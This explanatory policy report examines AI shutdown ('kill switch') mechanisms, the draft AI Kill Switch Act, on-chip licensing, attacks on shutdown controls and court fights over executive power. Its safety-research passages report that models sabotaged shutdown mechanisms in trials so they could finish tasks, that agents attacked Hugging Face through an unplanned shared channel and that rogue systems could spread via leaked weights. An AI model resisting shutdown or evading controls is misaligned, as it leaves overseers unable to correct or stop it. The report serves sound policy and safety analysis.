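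If the government requires the model's developer to stop running the model, the program gets no more answers from it. Orders the program has already placed still go ahead, and the retailer may have set it to switch to a rival's model when the first doesn't respond. The cloud company could shut the program down if it knew which customer's machine was running it. The bank could freeze payments, but it can't see the orders. The retailer is in the best position to act, but its staff may be asleep when the shutdown happens.

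Perez concludes that the developer, the business using the agent and the companies providing the infrastructure can each stop part of such a system, but none can stop all of it. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the company that operates the model, not to cloud hosts or to the services that carry an agent's requests to its tools. European law deals with several companies at once, but mostly by requiring them to notify one another, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

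The July attack was a harder case than the retailer's, because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at the time whose agents were responsible. The agents also exchanged messages in a way nobody had planned for, through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Closing the store might have broken up the group without stopping any individual agent. Perez found no law that addresses this kind of channel.

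He cites Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008, as a precedent. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. Nobody was in charge, and one participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Perez would give a public agency emergency power over infrastructure companies and require that, before an agent goes into use, a plan bind every company needed to stop it. This would fill a gap in the federal bill and would have helped with the retailer's agent, but it would also place duties on many firms that do not develop AI. A plan can only include the services somebody expects the agent to use, so it would be least useful for agents that find new tools as they work.

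### What has stopped harmful systems so far

Perez's incident study found that nothing stopped the AI system in about 80 per cent of cases, and it also shows what stopped the rest. Perez drew the incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses dating back to 2003. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 of those because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

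Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In the other 241 incidents, private organisations such as the developer stopped 76 systems, agencies or other executive bodies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, stopped only 32. Government orders therefore stopped the system in about 8 per cent of all incidents.

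Perez did not classify any incident as impossible to stop even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody stopped the system, someone had a usable way to stop it but did not use it. In the other 632, either the technical means did not exist or nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but something was missing | Authority missing | Technical means missing | Share missing authority |
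|---|---|---|---|
| **By type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By autonomy of the system** | | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Overall, authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases. Most of those cases involved deepfakes, fraud, biased scoring and similar harms, so the total is not strong support for giving officials a shutdown power. For example, American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, yet no court or agency halted it. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover COMPAS because the program is far below the Act's thresholds.

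The results for agents are more relevant to the bill, but there are only 35 such cases. Of the 30 in which technical means were missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, the kind that attacked Hugging Face. The figures for physical harm need similar care, because 18 of the 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

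Perez counts only two systems that resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Half the incidents in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show how often today's much more capable agents would resist.

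The database also contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to be reported, so the 80 per cent figure is probably too high for AI systems in general. The two language models agreed on what stopped a system in 80 per cent of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent. When Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed their answer in five.

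The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least certain result, since Perez reports no measure of agreement for it. He also chose to classify harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as gaps in authority. Someone who thought the main problem was the lack of a reliable way to detect such content would classify many of these harms as gaps in technology. That choice affects the results for agents and physical harm much less, though he did not register the breakdown in advance and treats it as exploratory.

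### A model whose weights are out

If a developer has published a model's weights, or thieves have copied them, a shutdown order to the developer would not stop the copies that other people are running.

Barnett and his co-authors propose four kinds of emergency measure that would help here. The first is to find the hardware a rogue system is running on, for example through its internet address. If the system has reached only a few data centres, officials could locate them and have them shut down. If copies are running on personal computers or a network of hacked machines, the search might be practically impossible.

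The second is to make it harder for the system to spread. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that each customer is a real, identifiable person, which would make it harder for an AI system to rent machines or earn money. Governments could also look for security holes before a rogue system exploits them, and urge the public not to help it.

Barnett and colleagues suggest research into last-resort measures: shutting down parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics across a wide area with electromagnetic pulse weapons, and using cyberweapons on a large scale. They are unsure whether even these would work against a system that had spread widely. Such measures would also cut off hospitals and water pumps, so a government could justify them only against an extraordinary threat.

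The fourth measure is meant for cases where the system may still be running. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would have circuit breakers, fail-safe mechanisms that keep one failure from setting off others. This may be the most useful of the four when weights are public, because it doesn't depend on finding the copies.

A stolen model may be easier to contain than a published one, at least at first. Thousands of people may have a published model within days, while a thief might have a single copy on rented machines, which the cloud company could switch off if investigators traced them quickly.

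Far fewer people can run a large open-weight model than can download one. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. One of the largest open-weight models, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla lists for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. Most people who want to use such a model therefore have to go through a hosting company. Orders to the main hosts could cut off many of those users. They would not stop anyone using a host abroad that ignored the order, or some of the most dangerous users, such as criminal groups and foreign governments with their own servers.

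A government has much more control over a model before its weights are published. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to restricting the release of dangerous models' weights, although such a rule would limit publication, not give the government the power to shut a system down. They think protecting weights from theft still needs significant work.

### Chips that need a licence to run

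On-chip licensing is the main proposal for stopping copies that nobody can find. Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that officials can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. He therefore proposes chips that stop by themselves unless they keep receiving permission to run.

In his design, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits, and each circuit controls some simple but essential part of the chip's work. Permission works as follows:

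1. The circuit generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authority, such as a regulator.
3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its part of the work.

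The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a thief who unplugged a chip to move it could not restart it without a new licence. With so many circuits, someone would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip.

Refusing to renew a chip's licence would be a slow way to stop a dangerous system. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not disable legitimate chips. If a licence lasted three days and the authority refused to renew it, a dangerous system could run for up to three more days. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but make accidental shutdowns more likely.

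The chip also can't detect which model it is running. Refusing a licence stops all work on that chip, so the authority would have to locate the dangerous model or refuse licences to many innocent users. Licensing is better suited to stolen or smuggled chips, whose holders would have trouble getting licences. It would do little to stop a stolen model running on chips for which an apparently respectable company held licences.

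Variants of the idea have been around for some time. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an earlier report, with contributors from universities and OpenAI, that suggested giving each chip a certificate that a regulator would renew. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed licences that would allow a set number of clock cycles, a chip's basic steps. That design relied on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Petrie considers firmware faster to introduce but more vulnerable to physical attack. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down, which would be less disruptive if the authority made a mistake.

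None of this is close to being a general off switch. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based controls their lowest readiness rating, which is for technologies without even a working prototype. The Center for a New American Security is less pessimistic and, according to Axios, thinks existing versions mainly need hardening.

Petrie's circuits would go into future chips, so the millions of chips already in use would keep working without a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that manufacturers would add such controls only if regulation or a treaty required them, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not require them. Licensing would also give attackers a new target, the keys used to sign licences.

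### How soon a capability becomes downloadable

The gap between the best hosted models and the best open-weight ones determines how long an order against hosted models can keep a dangerous capability out of general use. Most recent estimates put it at three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete.

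The lag may be longer for the abilities that matter most in an emergency. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in July. The best open-weight model was about four months behind on short hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the lag was around seven months. The institute considers the second result weaker evidence because it is based on few scenarios. For most of 2025, the institute estimated the overall lag at six to ten months, so it has been narrowing.

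Public tests may also overstate the ability of open-weight models, since developers can train on the published questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. All these estimates describe the best open-weight models, which need expensive servers. Tom's Hardware reported that the leading hosted model scored about ten points higher on one index than the best open-weight model that fits on one server, and 23 points higher than the best that fits on a single chip. A person with one powerful machine is therefore considerably more than four months behind.

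When people might misuse a capability, a shutdown order mainly gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a hosted model gains the ability to help amateurs break into power stations, and officials take a month to discover this and have it withdrawn. If downloadable models are four months behind hosted ones, about three months remain before anyone can download something comparable. Power companies could fix many weaknesses in that time, but only if someone told them what to fix.

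The June order concerned a capability of this kind, finding software flaws and demonstrating how to exploit them. By the end of October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* had reported that GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Because GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model that people can download and run themselves, no order can now withdraw it from everyone who has it.

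The lag between hosted and open-weight models matters much less if the danger is the behaviour of a particular system. If a hosted model is sabotaging its own monitoring, stopping it is worthwhile even if an open-weight model might do the same months later. The most capable models have so far mostly been hosted, so a law limited to hosted models would cover new dangers of this kind when they first appeared. That would change if open-weight models caught up. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, though the trend could easily change before then.

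## How shutdown controls can be attacked, fail or be triggered wrongly

A shutdown control can fail by not stopping a system that is doing harm (a missed stop) or by stopping one that should have kept running (a wrongful stop). Perez uses an escalator's stop button to show that even the simplest control has both problems. In the accident near Boston in February 2026, a missed stop occurred when riders walked past a working button while a man was trapped. A wrongful stop happens when someone presses the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can throw people down the steps.

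Guarding against wrongful shutdowns tends to make failures to stop in an emergency more likely, and vice versa. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. After an escalator accident in February, Boston's authority ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. But controls that everyone can reach also attract misuse. The British train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

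An AI company faces the same choice. It could let any engineer on duty halt a model, which might have helped at OpenAI in June, when the on-call team advised against stopping the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. But then one careless or malicious engineer could cut off millions of users. Requiring a director's approval would reduce that risk, but it could delay a shutdown if the director is asleep. Monitoring software involves a similar trade-off, because software that reacts to faint signs of trouble will raise more false alarms, and people learn to explain alarms away. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, staff blamed high-pressure alarms on a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

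### Weak points

Someone profiting from a dangerous system would want its shutdown control to fail, while a blackmailer or a hostile state might want to trigger it.

An attacker could cause a wrongful stop by impersonating someone entitled to order one. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. People can make the same mistake, especially under pressure. In June, according to an Anthropic source, officials gave the company a deadline more than four hours before the formal letter arrived. An impostor could exploit a gap like that, when staff expect urgent instructions but have no document to check. The draft AI Kill Switch Act does not specify how a company should verify an order. CISA could cover this in the voluntary shutdown standards that the draft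 requires it to publish within 180 days.

An attacker with stolen credentials, an employee with a grievance, or an employee coerced by criminals who have threatened their family can misuse shutdown controls without fooling anyone, because the software treats them all as authorised users. Better login security helps against stolen credentials but not against the employees, who can log in legitimately. Requiring a second person's approval helps in all three cases, but it slows down a genuine emergency stop.

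A shutdown control is itself software and can contain faults. In 2017 investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to prevent an emergency shutdown by reprogramming the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. The investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Procedures can also fail if nobody has tested or updated them. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) found that the federal framework for responding to communications emergencies was nearly a decade old and gave responsibilities to some organisations that no longer existed.

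An AI system may also interfere with its own shutdown. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs so that they could finish a task. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers put the command to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's. The trials were artificial, and the rate was about 16 per cent in a benchmark of more realistic, harmless scenarios. Axios reported in September that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Perez would therefore give the agent no say in whether a valid order applies to it.

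### Is a kill switch a backdoor?

O'Grady calls a mandated kill switch a backdoor, meaning a weakness that engineers deliberately build into a system and that attackers will try to exploit. How well the word fits depends on who controls the switch.

A kill switch mandate mostly doesn't give attackers a new way in if the developer carries out the government's shutdown order itself. The U.S. House draft of H.R. 9917 gives officials no access of their own to a company's systems. Providers of hosted models can already cut off their users, so an attacker who took over a provider's systems could do the same without any new law.

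The law could still increase the risk indirectly. OpenAI took nine days to find every copy of the models it was trying to stop in July. A company could solve that problem with one command that stops every copy at once, but anyone who stole access to the command could stop them all too. CISA would also hold companies' incident reports and the results of its inspections, which might help an attacker. The draft exempts nonpublic information from disclosure under freedom of information laws, but it sets no security standard for the shutdown capability.

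O'Grady's objection would apply fully if officials could themselves log in and stop models. One stolen government credential might give an attacker control over several companies' systems, and company employees would have no chance to question the instruction.

Chip licences that lapse unless an authority renews them have different weaknesses. Someone who stole the signing keys could keep unauthorised chips running when they should stop. An attack that disabled the renewal service would halt legitimate chips as their licences ran out. In the report that suggested renewable chip certificates, university and OpenAI researchers also warned that a badly implemented version could become a target for cybercriminals, according to Slashdot. The backdoor objection therefore applies to this design, even though it needs no shutdown signal.

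Perez found an older version of the same principle in an 1898 railway rule book. Railway staff put small explosive charges on the track to warn approaching drivers. A driver who heard an explosion but saw no further signal had to treat the missing signal as a sign of danger. Stopping by default makes sense when a stopped system is safer than a running one, which is less obviously true of an AI system monitoring hospital patients.

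### What earlier controls suggest

O'Grady's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze discovered a serious flaw in it. O'Grady says the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the government's access, but it actually let users keep the encryption while locking investigators out. O'Grady acknowledges that a kill switch differs from the Clipper Chip because it puts the availability of a service at risk rather than the secrecy of messages.

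The compromise of American telephone networks is a stronger precedent for the backdoor objection. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required telecoms providers to make their equipment compatible with court-ordered wiretaps. On 13 November 2024 the FBI and CISA (2024) announced that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecoms companies, stolen customers' call records and copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Blaze told lawmakers in April 2025 that the 1994 law had made the hack possible.

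It is well established that the hackers reached sensitive surveillance information, but less certain that they got in through the wiretap systems. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service noted that the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or the specific systems they targeted. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) later reported that investigators had concluded in 2024 that the group breached systems used for lawful interception. Even so, the hackers might have entered the networks another way and then found those systems.

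Government systems have been breached too. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in a system that stores records of whom its surveillance targets contact. Intruders had entered through a third party, and the breach exposed targets' phone numbers. This is evidence against giving officials direct access to AI companies' shutdown controls, but weaker evidence against H.R. 9917, which would leave those controls with the companies.

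The telecoms case also shows that a government can require access without keeping the security rules that should go with it. According to Decipher's *Government, Private Sector Officials Mull Telecom Security Woes* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission required carriers to take security measures in January 2025, after the hack, but reversed the decision in November. The commission called the requirement "unlawful and ineffective" and said carriers had already strengthened their defences.

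Shutdown controls differ from wiretap systems in what an intruder gains. A spy can collect private information from a wiretap system for months without anyone noticing, while using a shutdown control provides no information and reveals the intrusion almost immediately. A shutdown control would therefore be less useful to spies than to saboteurs, who might break in and wait for a crisis to use it.

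On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software that monitors computers for threats, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines without any attacker being involved. The update affected machines that were online during a 78-minute period, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong*. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. The Stack reported that CrowdStrike had relied on an automated validator to approve such updates and had not tested them on real machines.

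The CrowdStrike outage is the best precedent for an accidental shutdown, because software with broad control over other systems failed in many places at once. But staff had to repair each computer by hand. A provider that stopped a hosted model by mistake could restart it from its own servers, so most users would probably regain access much sooner. The CrowdStrike outage is closer to a faulty update to the controls inside AI chips, which could disable equipment that the manufacturer can't reach.

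On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any, because attackers would exploit them. Neither side published evidence of such a control in the H20. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers.

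O'Grady describes one of the American proposals, the Chip Security Act, as a mandate for kill switches in semiconductors. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would have required chips to verify their location, which does not in itself disable them. The dispute has limited relevance to hosted models, because a remote switch would take away some of the control that chip buyers expect after the sale, and customers of a hosted model never had that control.

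Smartphone laws are the best example of a kill switch mandate that people generally considered useful. In 2014, Minnesota and California passed laws requiring new phones to include a way of disabling them after a theft, from July 2015. Officials announced in early 2015 that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York in the twelve months after Apple added such a feature in September 2013. The fall came before the laws took effect, so it is evidence that the technology worked but not that the mandates did. The mandates made the feature standard, so that thieves could expect a stolen phone to be worthless.

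Phone kill switches reduced theft by removing the thieves' profit, but an AI mandate couldn't rely on that deterrent to prevent a model from malfunctioning. A phone's owner also decides when to use the switch, and a mistake disables one phone. A mistaken order to shut down a hosted model could affect every customer, none of whom had a say in it.

### When a correct stop causes harm

A justified shutdown can still be dangerous. On 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic when a fire broke out in its lead locomotive. Firefighters shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed. But that locomotive had been supplying the air brakes, and the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez uses the case to argue that the law has to consider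 what condition a shutdown leaves a system in.

Shutting down an AI agent partway through a task could cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent running a water plant has closed one valve and is about to open another when its model goes offline. The operator would have to find out which steps the agent had completed before restarting the pumps safely. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it doesn't define that state. The American draft has no equivalent requirement, although the Secretary would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

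The CrowdStrike failure gives some idea of what hospitals might face. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used scans of hospitals' internet-facing systems from before, during and after the failure, and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals with data, or 34 per cent. Of the 1,098 disrupted services examined, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including health records, medical images and fetal monitoring.

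In the study's scan of hospitals' network addresses, about 58 per cent of the outages ended within six hours and about 8 per cent lasted more than two days. The researchers observed the systems from outside, so they could not tell whether staff had found workarounds, and they did not measure harm to patients. The extent to which the figures apply to AI also depends on what hospitals use it for. Losing a tool that warns nurses about deteriorating patients could be fatal, while losing one that drafts letters is an inconvenience.

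A malicious shutdown would probably last longer than an accidental one. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a paper on the CrowdStrike incident, reports that hospitals forced onto emergency procedures by a successful cyberattack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million. An AI company whose shutdown control had been misused would also have to find the intruder before it could safely restore service.

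Hugging Face used AI-assisted monitoring to detect the July attack. If a company's monitoring depends on a hosted model, shutting down that model would weaken the company's defences, while attackers running their own copies of an open-weight model would be unaffected. An attacker might therefore try to provoke a shutdown just before breaking in.

The main protection is a fallback that works without the stopped system. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. He found no existing law that imposes one. The regulator would also need a fallback, because it might be using the model it has to stop. These arrangements are expensive, and staff can lose the skills to work without AI if they rarely do so.

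Restricting a system in stages, as Lieu proposes, would also reduce the harm. A company might first disable the dangerous capability, then give critical customers time to move to a backup before stopping the whole model. It could also test the shutdown procedure on a small share of its servers. After its failure, CrowdStrike promised more testing and gave customers more control over when they received updates. But customers can't choose the timing of an emergency stop, and each stage gives a system that resists shutdown more time to act. Staging is better suited to preventing human misuse than to stopping a model that is already sabotaging its controls.

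Drills can reveal missing backups and out-of-date contact lists, but they are planned interruptions and don't test everything. ControlAI's proposed five-minute shutdown would show whether companies can stop their services, but little about whether a hospital could manage without them for two days. A hospital could test that more safely by taking one department at a time off AI, with extra staff on duty.

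### Sharing the decision

A company or government can protect a shutdown control by dividing it among several people. Suppose there are five keyholders. At any given time, each has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, meaning an attacker can use their key, and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in a real emergency. All these events are independent.

If a shutdown needs three keys, an attacker must control at least three keyholders to cause a wrongful stop. The probability is

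10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

A justified stop fails if at least three keyholders are unavailable. The same calculation, with 10 per cent in place of 5, gives about 0.86 per cent. With only one keyholder, the figures would be 5 per cent and 10 per cent, so sharing the decision makes both failures much less likely. The number of keys required then determines the balance between them:

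| Keys required out of five | Chance that an attacker can trigger a stop | Chance that a justified stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The calculation assumes that compromised keyholders still cooperate with a justified stop. If an attacker could make them refuse, the chance of failure with three keys would rise from 0.86 per cent to about 2.4 per cent.

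Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. All five keyholders might use the same login system, and an attacker who broke into it would have every key. An additional 1 per cent chance of this would raise the probability of a wrongful stop from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. A telephone outage could make all the keyholders unavailable at once, and an additional 2 per cent chance of that would raise the probability of a missed stop from 0.86 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. Adding more keyholders would not help much in either case, because they would still share the login system or telephone network.

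The keyholders may also all rely on the same evidence. All five might in good faith approve a shutdown if a faulty monitor reported that a harmless model was copying its weights, or refuse one if a dangerous model falsified its records. Keyholders from different organisations, with separate logins and their own sources of evidence, would be less likely to fail together. But they would take longer to decide, which matters when an attack can spread in a few hours.

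## Who may order a shutdown and who can overrule them

Dividing a shutdown control among several keyholders makes theft and error less likely, but a law still has to specify who decides and by what rules. Some legal scholars and Anthropic's chief executive accept that a government may sometimes need to stop an AI system, but they object to a power without stated standards, evidence or a way to challenge the decision.

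### A power with conditions

Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein argued that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". Amodei proposed a power over releases with similar conditions. Perez, Klaassen and Frazier also want the law to specify who decides and on what grounds.

This position combines the view of kill switch supporters that officials should sometimes be able to overrule a company with the critics' view that unlimited power invites abuse. Its main difficulty is that gathering evidence, writing down reasons and hearing the other side take longer than giving an order.

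### The decision path in H.R. 9917

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, currently Markwayne Mullin, acting through CISA. In the draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, the process runs as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred. Neither of them can veto the decision.
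2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile.
4. The Secretary has five days to answer. Silence counts as a refusal.
5. The company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order, if it files within 60 days of the order.

For the first week, the only appeal the draft provides for the company is to the official who issued the order. The silence rule helps the company because the Secretary can't delay a court case by never answering, but it also means the Secretary never has to explain a refusal.

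The company might not have to wait a week. The draft doesn't require it to seek reconsideration before going to court, and rules out a stay (a suspension of the order) only during reconsideration. The company could presumably go straight to the D.C. Circuit and ask for a stay, but the draft sets no deadline for the court to rule and no standard for it to apply.

Officials could fine a company only after giving it notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The draft provides no hearing on a shutdown order, before or after, although an order could cost far more than a fine. Skipping the prior hearing is easy to defend in an emergency, but the lack of one a week later is harder to justify. Only the company can appeal, so a hospital that lost a model it relied on could not.

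The draft has no standard of proof either. The Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred, whereas California's proposal would require compelling evidence. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the determination, the actions ordered and the company involved, but the draft sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require anyone to publish it. An order would have no expiry date, and the company would not know what it had to do to have the order lifted.

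### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same appeals court has spent most of 2026 on a case that tests how well the court would protect a company from an official with a grudge. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to remove two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance of American citizens.

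On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The government could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from another supplier instead. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which described the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

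The government had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the California court ruled for the company in August. The court found that one designation was invalid under the statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to a law firm's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), the majority saw balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the Secretary's job and excused the lack of process because the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The majority also found no causal connection between the company's speech and the designation, which is hard to reconcile with the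 California ruling.

Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

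For a company facing a shutdown order, the time a court takes to rule is as worrying as the ruling itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They ruled on the case 206 days after the designation of 3 March. If a shutdown order lasted that long, most customers would have moved elsewhere before the company could win.

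H.R. 9917 would give judges a firmer basis for review than the procurement statute did, because the Secretary would have to find that a particular event had happened. A court can check that more easily than a prediction that a supplier might be dangerous. The bill's broad definition of loss of control weakens this protection. So does the court's willingness to excuse missing process because of urgency, since officials could claim urgency for almost any emergency order.

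The D.C. Circuit does not always defer to the executive. It struck down an Energy Department emergency order that would have kept a Michigan coal plant open, and on 4 December it refused to reconsider, according to *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (Goldberg, 2026). But judges are more familiar with power stations than with frontier models, and Anthropic's case centred on national security.

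The quarrel also makes the June order harder to judge. Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Because the government published no standards or findings, outsiders had no good way to rule out that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, though Hegseth's comment is not evidence that it did.

### When the company holds the switch

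The Pentagon's supporters fear the opposite, that a company could disable tools the government depends on. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter access to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The institute wants officials who answer to the president and the public to make decisions about war.

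How much control Anthropic had is in dispute. *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* (Batt, 2026) describes a hearing in March at which the Pentagon stressed the "privileged access" that developers keep after a model is in use. Anthropic denied that it could alter a deployed model at all. The government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version it had supplied, after deployment. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

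A commander can't plan around a system that a supplier might withdraw during an operation, so the fear behind the supply-chain risk designation is reasonable even if the designation was not. But many other suppliers could also withdraw what they provide. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by warning that it would cut off a government that didn't pay its bills.

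A kill switch law would sharpen this conflict. H.R. 9917 would require every covered developer to be able to stop inference and cut off users' access. A company that can do this on the government's instructions can usually also do it on its own initiative, and the Pentagon treated a similar ability as a threat.

The draft has no exception for models that the government uses, and it does not require Homeland Security to consult the Secretary of Defense. Homeland Security could therefore shut down a model that the military was using in combat. Congress could require consultation with affected agencies and bar developers from cutting off essential government services without notice unless ordered to. It could also let agencies run critical models on their own machines. The developer could no longer shut down those copies, so someone in the government would need the duty and the means to do it.

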